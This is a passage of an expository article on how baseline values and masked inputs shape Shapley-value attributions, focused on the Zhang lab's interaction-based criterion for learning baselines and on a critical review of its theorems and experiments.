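# Baseline values and masked inputs for Shapley values in the work of Quanshi Zhang's lab

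## Shapley values and the problem of the missing input

Attribution is the task of dividing a single output of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.8, an attribution method returns one number for each column of the application (salary, age, outstanding debt and so on), measuring how far that column raised or lowered the score. Many such methods compare the model's output with an input variable present and with it absent. An input variable is one unit of the input, such as a table column, a pixel, an image patch or a word. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with one of them empty, so the absent variable has to be replaced with something, usually a fixed number called the baseline value. The attribution scores depend on this replacement. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey,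 *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the meaning of absence is among the most consequential of them.

Quanshi Zhang's lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has worked on this problem since 2021. Its main paper, *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), proposes a test of whether a baseline value really removes a variable and a way to learn baseline values that pass the test.

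### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953, for cooperative games. A group of players earns a reward together and has to share it out fairly. Let N be the set of all n players, and let v(S) be what a subset S would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of the set S arrive before player i when all n players arrive in random order. With three players, this weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single-player sets, and 1/3 for the set of both other players. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

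It is the only way of sharing the reward that has four properties, known as axioms:

- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the reward scores zero.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set of others score the same.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole reward, v(N) − v(∅).

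To explain a network, researchers treat the input variables as players and the network's output, such as its score for the class "cat", as the reward. The Shapley value of a variable is then a sum over every subset of the other variables. Because n variables have 2^n subsets, researchers usually estimate the value from a sample of subsets when the input is larger than a small table.

### Masked samples

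A player can be absent from a game while the others play on. Setting a model's input to zero does not always make that input absent, because a zero can be informative. A zero in the salary column describes an applicant with no income, which a model for predicting default will treat as important. A black pixel can likewise be part of a pupil or a shadow. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physical equations, compares a model of heat, where a zero means that a cell has no heat, with a model of fluid moving through rock, where the input is permeability and a zero blocks the flow.

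The standard construction is the masked sample, x_S. Variables in the set S keep their values from the input x, and every other variable i takes its baseline value b_i. The network's output on x_S serves as v(S). When all variables are present, x_N is the original input, and when none are present, x_∅ consists entirely of baseline values.

Even the small model f = x1·x2 shows how much Shapley values depend on the baseline b. At the input (1, 1), its output is 1, and we can compare the Shapley values under two baselines.

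| Variables present | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| x1 only | f(1, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| x2 only | f(0, 1) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | f(1, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |

With baseline (0, 0), adding the second variable produces the whole output, whichever variable it is, so the two share the credit. With baseline (1, 0), adding x2 produces the whole output in either order, and adding x1 never changes anything. Both pairs of scores are exact Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms, but they belong to different games because changing the baseline changed v.

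The zero for x1 in the second column follows from a general rule. If a variable's actual value equals its baseline value, then x_S and x_{S∪{i}} are the same input for every S, so every difference in the formula is zero and the variable scores zero however the network uses it. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that, for yes-or-no data with an all-zero baseline, a "no" can never receive credit or blame. For example, if a loan application were rejected because it had no guarantor, the missing guarantor would still score zero.

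### Masking methods in use when the lab began

By 2020, explanation methods removed variables in many different ways. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) tabulates more than twenty methods by how they do it. Five kinds of masking matter for what follows.

Zero masking sets every b_i to 0. It is common and takes little compute, but it has the problems just described. In images, it also adds black dots, which Ren and colleagues regard as new information for the network to react to.

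Mean masking sets b_i to the variable's average over the data set. This is the same as zero masking on standardised data, where every column has an average of zero. The average avoids impossible values such as zero permeability, but it can introduce other odd values, such as 0.4 for a variable that is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. In images, it leaves grey patches whose borders may look like edges.

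Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so the baseline differs from image to image. It removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours. A blurred forehead, for example, is still recognisable, so blurring only partly removes the variable.

Marginal masking gives up the single fixed value. It fills the absent variables with values from a randomly drawn data point, runs the model, repeats this many times and averages the outputs:

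v(S) = E_{x'}[ f(x_S, x'_{N∖S}) ]

The method draws values for the missing variables without regard to the variables still present, so it can combine a six-year-old's age with a pensioner's income. More draws also require more computation.

Conditional masking draws the absent variables from their distribution given the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The filled-in inputs are now realistic in principle, but the conditional distribution is very hard to know in practice. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the training examples that match x on the variables in S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this estimate can fail badly when each value in x is unique in the data, as is likely with continuous measurements. Fixing any one variable then leaves x itself as the only match, so the first variable added is credited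 with the entire difference in output and the others with none. After averaging over all orders, every variable has the same score, whatever the model computes.

### The dispute over realistic inputs

Marginal and conditional masking agree when the variables are independent, but in real data they seldom are. Much of the debate in the years around 2020 was about which to prefer. Fixed baselines belong with marginal masking in this debate, because both produce inputs unlike any in the data.

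Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the case for realism in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that a network's behaviour on inputs far from its training data is essentially uncontrolled, so an explanation built from such inputs may describe accidents of that behaviour. To show actual errors, they built a dataset of 10,000 points for which the correct explanations were known. Each point had 20 variables, all noisy readings of one hidden bit, except that in 1% of the points the first five variables read the opposite bit. They trained a detector that found these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five variables. With marginal masking, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because splicing data points together created new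 outliers. Conditional masking did far better, but Frye and colleagues had written the distribution themselves and could sample from it directly, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

Their second experiment examined how a network's dependence on a feature can be concealed. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. With marginal masking, the importance of sex dropped to zero in the fine-tuned network. The explanations of the two networks were similar with conditional masking, as expected for models that behave almost alike on real people.

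The opposing case, made by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, uses the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. Both variables are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. At the input (1, 1), conditional masking gives x2 a score of 1/4, the same as x1, because learning x2 reveals x1. Marginal masking gives x2 a score of 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal masking is correct, because an explanation of a model should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value, and setting an input, unlike observing it, gives no information about the others. They add that SHAP, the widely used software package for Shapley explanations, had been defined with conditional expectations but computed marginal ones as an approximation, and that the approximation was better than the definition.

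Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used three of its ten variables, but conditional masking gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They worry that such scores could lead a fairness auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a protected attribute. Frye and colleagues would accept that unused variables can get non-zero scores but dispute that this is a problem. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a model can discriminate without using the column for sex, and an auditor should want to know. The disagreement is partly about what the scores should measure. Marginal and fixed-baseline scores describe the function that the model computes, while conditional scores describe the information that each variable carries about the output, and it is hard to see how one number could do both.

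Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single fixed baseline and support it with a uniqueness theorem. Apart from minor technical conditions, Shapley values computed this way are the only attributions that satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. The first is that changing units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores. The second is that if the output never falls as a variable rises, raising that variable never lowers its score. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it does not determine which one to use, and both columns of the table above satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful. For a rejected loan applicant, one can set the baseline equal to the applicant's own values for age and anything else that cannot be changed. Those variables then score zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on. Sundararajan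 and Najmi concede that in some situations no baseline is compelling, and suggest averaging over many.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, proved that changing a model only where data are rare can shift its explanation without limit, under both a fixed baseline and conditional masking. They then repeated the census experiment with a model deliberately biased by sex, fine-tuning it so that more than 99% of its test predictions stayed the same. The score for sex turned negative under fixed-baseline and marginal masking. It fell by more than half under conditional masking, which Frye and colleagues had presented as safe from this kind of tampering.

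Their own proposal multiplies the model's output on a masked sample by the probability density p of that sample:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_{N∖S}) · p(x_S, b_{N∖S})

Unrealistic samples then have little effect on the scores, and the score for sex barely changed in the census test. This definition also has a uniqueness theorem, based on a different list of axioms. However, the scores now explain the product of output and density, so a variable can receive credit merely for making the input look typical. When Yeh and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from photographs, their method was the best of three at lowering the product, but an ordinary fixed baseline was better at lowering the output itself. The formula also still requires a choice of b.

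Researchers still represent missing inputs in different ways. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists three common ways to handle missing variables for tree-based models alone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight definitions of absence on tabular risk data, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. No definition scored best on every numerical measure, and none reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, though several made the reviewers more confident. The zero baseline scored best on a standard test of faithfulness to the model, but reviewers found its explanations among the most confusing.

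### A baseline chosen for its output

Most of these proposals define absence by the data or the user's needs, but Izzo and colleagues define it by the model's output. When a decision depends on a threshold, such as granting a loan if the predicted probability of repayment exceeds 0.5, an input with output exactly 0.5 gives the decision-maker no reason to choose either way. They call this output neutral and require the baseline to produce it. Many inputs do, so they narrow the choice by setting each variable to its percentile p if increasing it raises the output, and to its percentile 1 − p if increasing it lowers the output. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output of a single-layer network rises from its lowest value to its highest, and under mild conditions it must pass through 0.5.

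To find a neutral baseline for a deeper network, the method splits the model into many single-layer pieces and works backwards, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. In a small test on credit-card default data, the neutral baseline ranked the variables best, judged by how much performance fell when the model was retrained without the top-ranked ones. In another small test, on synthetic data, averaging over baselines drawn from the data did better. The model's confidence fell steadily to zero as variables were removed only when the neutral baseline was used. This result is partly built in, because the neutral baseline is chosen so that the model has no confidence when every variable is masked.

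Neutrality also constrains only one of the 2^n masked samples, the one with every variable absent. In the example of f = x1·x2, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give an output of 0, so a rule based only on that output would accept either, although they divide the credit quite differently. The criterion of Ren and colleagues uses all the masked samples by measuring the interactions between variables that remain under a given baseline.

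## Defining absence by the interactions that remain, 2021 to 2023

The lab's proposal first appeared in *Learning Baseline Values for Shapley Values*, which Ren, Chen and colleagues (2021) posted on the preprint server arXiv in May. The four researchers later revised and renamed the paper, which appeared in 2023 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The new title contains "Absence States" in the conference version and "Masked States" in the arXiv version, but both are the same paper.

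In the 2021 version, Ren and colleagues set two requirements for a baseline value. It should be a constant, so that the Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. They argue that conditional masking can break the linearity and dummy axioms. The baseline value should also put the variable in a "no-signal state", in which the variable gives the network no information. Ren and colleagues examine which combinations of variables still affect the output, whereas Frye and colleagues judge a masked sample by its resemblance to real data, and Izzo and colleagues by whether its output is neutral.

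In their example, a network classifies a photograph of a bird. The patches on the bird's head, such as the eye, the beak and the forehead, together form a head pattern that raises the score for the correct class. This effect needs all the patches, so masking any one of them should remove it. A good baseline for the forehead removes the head pattern and every other pattern that involves the forehead, without creating new ones. A black patch could create a new pattern if the network responded to the patch's border as an edge.

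This standard allows a masked sample to look unnatural. Ren and colleagues argue that unrealistic inputs do harm mainly by triggering abnormal interactions inside the network, so a baseline that triggers as few interactions as possible should reduce the harm. This only partly answers the argument for realistic inputs, and they claim only to alleviate the problem.

### The Harsanyi dividend

Applying the test requires a measure of the effect that belongs to a set of variables acting together and to no smaller set. Such an effect is an interaction, which the 2023 paper calls a "causal pattern". Ren and colleagues measure it with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity that the economist John Harsanyi introduced for cooperative games:

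I_S = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(x_L)

Here v(x_L) is the network's output on the masked sample x_L. For the smallest sets, the formula gives:

- I_∅ = v(x_∅)
- I_{1} = v(x_{1}) − v(x_∅)
- I_{1,2} = v(x_{1,2}) − v(x_{1}) − v(x_{2}) + v(x_∅)

The effect of a single variable is the change in output when that variable is added to a fully masked input. The effect of a pair is their joint contribution minus what each contributes alone. This equals the effect of one variable when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. For a larger set S, the interaction I_S is the output v(x_S) minus the interactions of all smaller subsets of S. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in S.

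Theorem 1 is that the interactions add up to the network's output, both on the original input and on every one of the 2^n masked samples:

v(x_S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} I_L, for every S ⊆ N

It can be proved by substituting the definition of the dividend into the right-hand side and collecting terms. The output for each proper subset of S appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only v(x_S) remains.

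The theorem comes from a companion paper from the lab, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to represent a network's output as a "causal graph". For the sentence "sit down and take it easy", one node corresponds to the set {take, it, easy}. The node switches on only when all three words are present, and then adds a fixed effect that pushes the output towards the meaning "calm down". The graph's output is the sum of the effects of the nodes that are on.

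"Causal" here describes the model's computation. In the companion paper, Ren and colleagues state that they study the mathematical relation between a network's input and output, not the true causes that may underlie the data. For example, a large interaction between salary and age in a loan model means that the model's score depends on the two in combination, but it is not evidence that they affect whether people repay.

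Theorem 2, which Harsanyi had already proved for games, connects interactions to Shapley values:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N, i ∈ S} I_S / |S|

Each interaction's effect is divided equally among its members, and a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. This explains the two pairs of scores for the model f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), the only interaction is I_{1,2} = 1, and each variable receives half. With baseline (1, 0), the only interaction is I_{2} = 1, and x2 receives all of it. A baseline that produces misleading interactions therefore usually produces misleading Shapley values.

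### How wrong baselines multiply interactions

Theorems 3 and 4 concern a function that consists of a single product:

f(x) = w · Π_{j ∈ S} (x_j − d_j)

Setting any x_j to d_j makes the whole product zero, so Ren and colleagues take d_j to be the correct baseline for x_j. With correct baselines, the output is zero for every masked sample that lacks a member of S, and there is exactly one interaction, I_S = f(x). By Theorem 3, if m′ of the baselines are wrong, the same function can appear to contain up to 2^m′ interactions. By Theorem 4, the number of these with order k is the binomial coefficient "m′ choose k − |S| + m′", for k from |S| − m′ to |S|.

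A small rearrangement shows why this happens. For any baseline b_j,

x_j − d_j = (x_j − b_j) + (b_j − d_j)

Masking x_j sets x_j − b_j to zero but does not change the other part of the factor, the constant b_j − d_j. If the baseline is correct, this constant is zero, so masking the variable makes the whole factor zero. An incorrect baseline makes the constant nonzero, and multiplying out m′ such two-part factors gives 2^m′ terms. Each term is a separate interaction among the variables that contribute x_j − b_j to it.

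If S has five variables and two of their baselines are wrong, there are four interactions: one of order 3, two of order 4 and one of order 5. However many baselines are wrong, only one interaction contains all of S, and the rest are of lower order. A function that needs all its variables at once therefore looks like a mixture of simpler effects when baselines are wrong.

A function of two variables is enough to show the problem. Let f = w(x1 − 2)(x2 − 3) and let the input be (3, 4), so the output is w. The table compares the correct baseline, (2, 3), with the baseline (1, 1).

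| Variables present | Output with (2, 3) | Interaction with (2, 3) | Output with (1, 1) | Interaction with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2w | 2w |
| x1 only | 0 | 0 | −2w | −4w |
| x2 only | 0 | 0 | −w | −3w |
| Both | w | w | w | 6w |

The effect of x1 alone under the baseline (1, 1) is −2w − 2w = −4w, and the effect of x2 alone is −w − 2w = −3w. The effect of the pair is w + 2w + w + 2w = 6w. The four interactions add up to w, as Theorem 1 requires.

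Theorem 2 then gives the Shapley values. The correct baselines split the single interaction w into (w/2, w/2). With the baseline (1, 1), x1 receives −4w + 3w = −w, and x2 receives −3w + 3w = 0 because two large effects cancel out. If w is positive, x1 appears to lower the output and x2 to have no effect, although both variables exceed their d_j by the same amount and play the same role in the function.

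The scores (−w, 0) are still correct in the narrower sense that they add up to the change in output, which falls from 2w at (1, 1) to w at (3, 4). They are wrong only if absence means the value at which a variable's interaction disappears. The theorems show what follows from that definition but do not prove that it is the right one.

### The baseline with the fewest interactions

For a trained network, nobody can read the values d_j off a formula. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that minimises the number of salient interactions, meaning those whose effects are clearly different from zero:

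b* = argmin_b Σ_x |Ω_b(x)|

Ω_b(x) is the set of salient interactions for the sample x when b supplies the baseline values, and the sum runs over samples.

The justification is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. By Theorem 1, the interactions under any baseline reproduce the network's outputs exactly, so no baseline is more accurate than another. Ren and colleagues also observe in the companion paper that changing the baselines never worsens the fit and alters only how sparse the interactions are. The paper also reports that trained networks of several kinds have few salient interactions, so it is reasonable to look for baselines that give a low count.

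Ren and colleagues use the same principle to answer an objection about ambiguity. The term 1.5·x3·(x4 − 1) is one interaction if left as a product, but multiplying it out gives two, 1.5·x3·x4 and −1.5·x3. They choose the version with fewer interactions, which corresponds to a baseline of 1 for x4. This choice changes the scores. At x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, the term equals −1.5. With baselines of 0 for x3 and 1 for x4, each variable scores −0.75. With baselines of 0 for both, x3 scores −1.5 and x4 scores 0.

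For the model f = x1·x2, the criterion can determine baseline values where requiring a neutral output cannot. The table gives the number of non-zero interactions, excluding the constant I_∅, for every input where each variable is 0 or 1.

| Input | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
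| Total | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) each produce one interaction at the input (1, 1). Over all four inputs, (0, 0) produces the fewest interactions, and it is also the baseline that makes the product zero whenever either variable is missing.

### Objections to the criterion

Originally, a good baseline was one that removed the interactions involving a masked variable and created no new ones. Every baseline meets the first requirement. Ren and colleagues prove that masking variable i sets every interaction containing i to zero, because adding i to a set no longer changes the input and the terms of the dividend cancel in pairs. The proof doesn't depend on the value of b_i, so it holds equally for a black pixel, an average or a random number. By the same rule, a variable equal to its baseline always scores zero. The choice of baseline therefore depends entirely on how many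 interactions appear in the unmasked input.

Theorem 1 also holds for any baseline. It is an identity with 2^n interactions for 2^n outputs, and it would hold even if the outputs were random numbers. Ren and colleagues do not claim that it selects a baseline, so the argument for choosing one rests on Occam's razor, which fits the case imperfectly. Occam's razor is normally used to compare explanations of the same facts, but two baselines produce different sets of masked samples, and the only output they are certain to share is the one for the original input. The network may behave in a more complicated way around one baseline than around another, in which case the longer list of interactions would be an accurate description.

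Theorems 3 and 4 also cover only a single product, which a trained network may not resemble. The criterion is least useful for variables that do not interact with others. In the function f = 2x1 + 3x2, the only effects that depend on the input are 2(x1 − b1) and 3(x2 − b2). Almost every baseline gives the same number of effects, but each effect is also its variable's Shapley value and depends directly on b. Ren and colleagues accept that such variables have no clearly correct baseline. When they wrote down correct baselines for a set of test functions, they assigned none to variables that did not interact with others.

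A variable that belongs to several interactions can have more than one best baseline. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the output is the sum of a variable f and two products, P and Q, that both contain the variable a:

P = (a − 0.5)(b − 3)(c + 2)

Q = (a + 0.5)(d − 3)(e + 2)

A baseline of 0.5 for a keeps P whole but splits Q into two interactions, {a, d, e} and {d, e}. A baseline of −0.5 does the reverse. Both baselines give the same total, and any other value would split both products.

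The two baselines can still give very different scores. Take a = 1.5, b = d = 4 and c = e = −1, with baselines of 3 for b and d and −2 for c and e. The products then equal 1 and 2. Changing the baseline of a from 0.5 to −0.5 raises its score from 2/3 to 4/3, and lowers the scores of b and c from 1/3 to 1/6 and those of d and e from 5/6 to 2/3. Ren and colleagues call the two values equivalent, and suggest that a variable may have different optimal baselines "from different perspectives". The values are equivalent in the number of interactions, but a user who wants to know how much a contributed would get an answer twice as large with −0.5 as with 0.5. Ren and colleagues excluded variables with conflicting interactions from their tests on synthetic functions because the correct baseline was too hard to determine.

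Using the input itself as the baseline is also a trivial solution, because every masked sample is then identical to the original. All interactions disappear except the constant I_∅, and every Shapley value is zero. No baseline can give a single sample fewer interactions among its variables, as the zero in the last column of the table above illustrates. The formal definition avoids this solution by summing over samples, since one fixed baseline cannot equal many different inputs. However, Ren and colleagues also allow a separate baseline for each sample, and in that case the number of interactions alone does not rule out the trivial solution.

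Sharing a baseline helps only if the samples are varied enough. One counterexample is f = x1·x2 + x3·x4 with ten samples. In nine of them all four variables are 1, and in the tenth x1 is 0 and the others are 1. The all-zero baseline makes both products zero and leaves two interactions in each of the nine samples and one in the tenth, 19 in total. The all-one baseline leaves one interaction across all ten samples, or 11 if the constant I_∅ is counted in each sample. The criterion would therefore select the all-one baseline, which gives every variable in the nine all-one samples a Shapley value of zero.

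In the companion paper, Ren and colleagues start each baseline at the variable's average over the data and keep it within a small range of that value while they reduce the strength of the interactions. This excludes the trivial solution for any input far from the average, but it also means that the definition of absence now comes partly from the data average instead of entirely from the interactions. They write that defining optimal baseline values remains an open problem.

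The number of interactions also depends on which output is being explained. The logarithm of x1·x2 is log x1 + log x2, in which the two variables do not interact under any positive baseline, so the baseline that gives the fewest interactions for a probability may not give the fewest for its logarithm. Ren and colleagues mostly use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), and correctly state that their method also applies to other outputs. However, it may return different baselines for them.

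Even where the definition gives a clear answer, direct search can rarely find it. An input of 20 variables has more than a million possible interactions, and an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2^784. Ren and colleagues needed a quantity they could compute from a sample of masked inputs and that would fall as the surplus interactions disappeared. Theorem 4 suggested one, because the interactions that wrong baselines add to a product are all of lower order than the original.

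## Learning the baselines and testing them

The most direct way to use Theorem 4 is to add up the sizes of all interactions up to some order k, over many samples, and search for the baseline values that make the total smallest:

L(b) = Σ_x Σ_{|S| ≤ k} |I_S(x | b)|

This is still too much work for an image. The 784 pixels of a small picture form about 80 million sets of three, and each of those interactions takes eight runs of the network. Ren and colleagues therefore penalise a cheaper quantity, the marginal benefit, which is the change in output when variable i joins a set S of other variables:

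Δv_i(S) = v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} I_{L∪{i}}

Computing a marginal benefit takes only two runs of the network, however large S is. Its order m is the number of variables in S. As the right-hand side shows, the marginal benefit is the sum of all the interactions that i forms with members of S, so a marginal benefit of order m contains no interaction of order higher than m + 1. Averaging the marginal benefits over all sets S of size m gives the Shapley value of order m, φ_i^(m). The ordinary Shapley value is the average of φ_i^(m) from m = 0 to n − 1.

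The method has two alternative loss functions, both of which penalise orders up to a limit λ:

L_Shapley(b) = Σ_x Σ_i Σ_{m ≤ λ} |φ_i^(m)|

L_marginal(b) = Σ_x Σ_i Σ_{m ≤ λ} E_{|S|=m} |Δv_i(S)|

L_Shapley combines a variable's effects across contexts before taking the absolute value, so effects that raise the output can cancel those that lower it. L_marginal takes the absolute value of each effect first, which prevents this cancellation.

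For example, the table gives the marginal benefit of any one variable in the function f = x1·x2·x3·x4 when all four inputs are 1.

| Other variables present | Baseline 0 for all | Baseline 0.5 for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

With λ = 2, the loss excludes the last row. The all-zero baseline then has zero loss on this input and every other input of zeros and ones. The baseline of 0.5 has a positive loss, which falls as the baseline moves towards zero.

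### Running the search

Every baseline value starts at zero or at the variable's average. In each round, the program draws some of the variables, then draws 100 random sets of other variables for each of them and each order. It runs the network on the corresponding masked samples, computes the loss and adjusts the baseline values by gradient descent. For images, it uses 100 randomly chosen pixels. Ren and colleagues set λ to half the number of variables for tabular data and a fifth of it for images. For colour photographs, they divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and learn one colour per cell, or 192 numbers in total.

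On real data, they apply L_Shapley to the log-odds of the correct class. They apply L_marginal to the activations of the network's last hidden layer, because every activation then helps determine the baselines. The L_marginal baselines therefore suppress interactions in all of these activations, including any that hardly affect the class being explained.

The following times are for a single consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090.

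| Data | Network | Input variables | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Five-layer network | 12 | 1,000 | 1 h 3 min |
| German credit | Five-layer network | 20 | 1,000 | 1 h 33 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet | 28 × 28 | 200 | 2 h 32 min |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | ResNet-20 | 32 × 32 | 200 | 3 h 44 min |

If all samples share one set of baseline values, the values need to be learned only once for each network. An hour is a long time for a table of 12 columns, where zero or mean masking takes almost no time, but it's reasonable for a model that will need thousands of explanations.

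### Where the loss departs from the definition

The loss is only a substitute for the number of interactions, and the two can disagree. Consider a variable that acts alone, through a term w·x_i. Its marginal benefit is w(x_i − b_i) whatever else is present, so it adds

(λ + 1) · |w| · Σ_x |x_i − b_i|

to the loss. The median of x_i over the samples minimises this sum. The number of interactions gives no clear answer for such a variable, but the loss gives one, and takes it entirely from the data. For a salary column, the median is a sensible reference point. For a yes-or-no column it is whichever answer is more common, so if 70% of applicants own a home, the learned baseline is "owns a home" and home ownership scores zero for all of them.

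Genuine low-order interactions also add to the loss. Suppose a model has ten variables, λ is 5, and two of the variables form the product x1·x2. If each of the two is 1 independently with the same probability, both losses are lower with a baseline of 0 for the pair until that probability reaches about 81%. Above that, they are lower with a baseline of 1, although the product is zero only when a variable is 0. This could also happen with real tables, where skewed columns are common.

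In practice, the substitute works as intended. On the census network, learned baselines gave weaker low-order interactions than zero baselines, and on 20 samples of credit data, L_Shapley reduced the number of salient interactions.

### Measuring what masking removes

To compare masking methods on images, Ren and colleagues define a ratio R:

R = E_x[ (Σ_S |I′_S| − Σ_S |I_S^noise|) / Σ_S |I_S| ]

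They mask a random selection of an image's cells and add up the sizes of the resulting interactions, I′_S. They then subtract the total for an image of white noise, because noise always sets off some weak interactions, and divide by the total for the original image. The resulting ratio, R, is raised both by old interactions that survive the masking and by new ones that the masking creates. In a separate check, the average size of an interaction was 5.53 in a normal image and 0.23 in white noise, which supports treating interactions as a sign of information.

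The results come from 20 images per data set, each divided into 8 × 8 cells.

| Masking | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baselines did best on both datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and a modest one on MNIST, where mean masking came second. None of the older methods did consistently well. Mean masking was nearly four times better than zero masking on MNIST but worse than zero masking on CIFAR-10.

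These figures are hard to check. An image of 64 cells has 2^64 possible interactions, so the sums must be estimates, but Ren and colleagues do not explain how they made them. They also do not say which baseline defines the interactions in the formula. If it were the same one that masks the cells, masking would remove every interaction involving a masked cell and leave the others unchanged, so the total could not grow and R could not exceed 1. R was 1.17 for zero masking, so either the calculation used a different baseline or the estimates were poor. The learned baselines were also trained to reduce interactions, so a low R shows that the training worked, which is weaker evidence than success on an unrelated measure would be.

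### Functions with known baselines

Nobody knows the correct baseline for a pixel in a photograph, so Ren and colleagues also tested the method on formulas. They generated 100 functions of variables that are 0 or 1, using sums, products, powers and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, the term sigmoid(3·x1·x2 − 3·x3 − 1.5) exceeds 0.5 only if x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0. They treat the interaction as present in this rare state, so the correct baselines are the opposite values: 0 for x1 and x2, and 1 for x3. They count a learned baseline as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true one.

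The method recovered between 98.06% and 98.70% of the baselines, depending on the loss and the starting point. A high score is easier to get on this test because most of the true baselines are 0. In the 20 functions printed in the paper's appendix, 187 of the 217 true baselines are 0, so answering 0 every time would score 86% on them. But the method scored just as well when every baseline started at 1, so it was finding the right values rather than keeping the ones it started with.

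A harder set of problems came from ten functions that Tsang, Cheng and Liu published in 2018 to test methods that detect interactions. Ren and colleagues left out 31 of the functions' 92 variables because they have no single correct baseline. The method chose the correct baseline for 53 to 56 of the remaining 61 (87% to 92%). Always choosing the lower value would have been correct for 41. Ren and colleagues attribute some of the errors to functions with no strong interactions.

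In both tests, the "true" baseline is the one that makes a function's interactions simplest, which is also what the method looks for. The tests do check how well the method searches, since its loss is an approximation and could have led to different baselines. They cannot show that the simplest baseline is the right way to represent an absent variable. Someone who thinks an absent variable should take a typical value would reject these "true" baselines, so the method's 98% result would not give them a reason to change their mind.

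### The 100% score

The paper tests the computed Shapley values on functions that are sums of products, some with a constant subtracted from a variable, as in 3.2·x1·x2 + 1.5·x3·(x4 − 1). Each variable in an input is 1 with probability 0.7. The true Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its variables, and a computed value counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true one.

| Method | Correct scores |
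|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' baselines | 100% |
| Zero | 82.88% |
| SHAP (marginal masking) | 81.25% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Frye and colleagues (conditional masking) | 66.00% |
| Kernel SHAP | 33.88% |

The main text attributes the 100% to learned baselines, but the appendix refers to "the optimal baseline values defined in this paper", and a worked example settles the matter. The function is

f = −2.62·x1 − 5·x3 − 1.98·x6·(x4 − 0.94) + 1.15·(x5 − 0.91) − 4.23·x7

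and the input has x1 = 0 and every other variable equal to 1. The score for x5 in the paper's own row is 0.10, which is 1.15 × (1 − 0.91), so the baseline for x5 must have been 0.91. No search could have found that number. Because x5 acts alone, its term is the same as 1.15·x5 − 1.05, and nothing in the function's outputs reveals how someone chose to write the constant. The baselines must have been read off the formula, as the true scores were, so agreement was guaranteed. The 100% says nothing about how well the learning works.

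The SHAP row in the same example contains an error. For a variable that acts alone, marginal masking gives the coefficient times the difference between the variable's value and its average.

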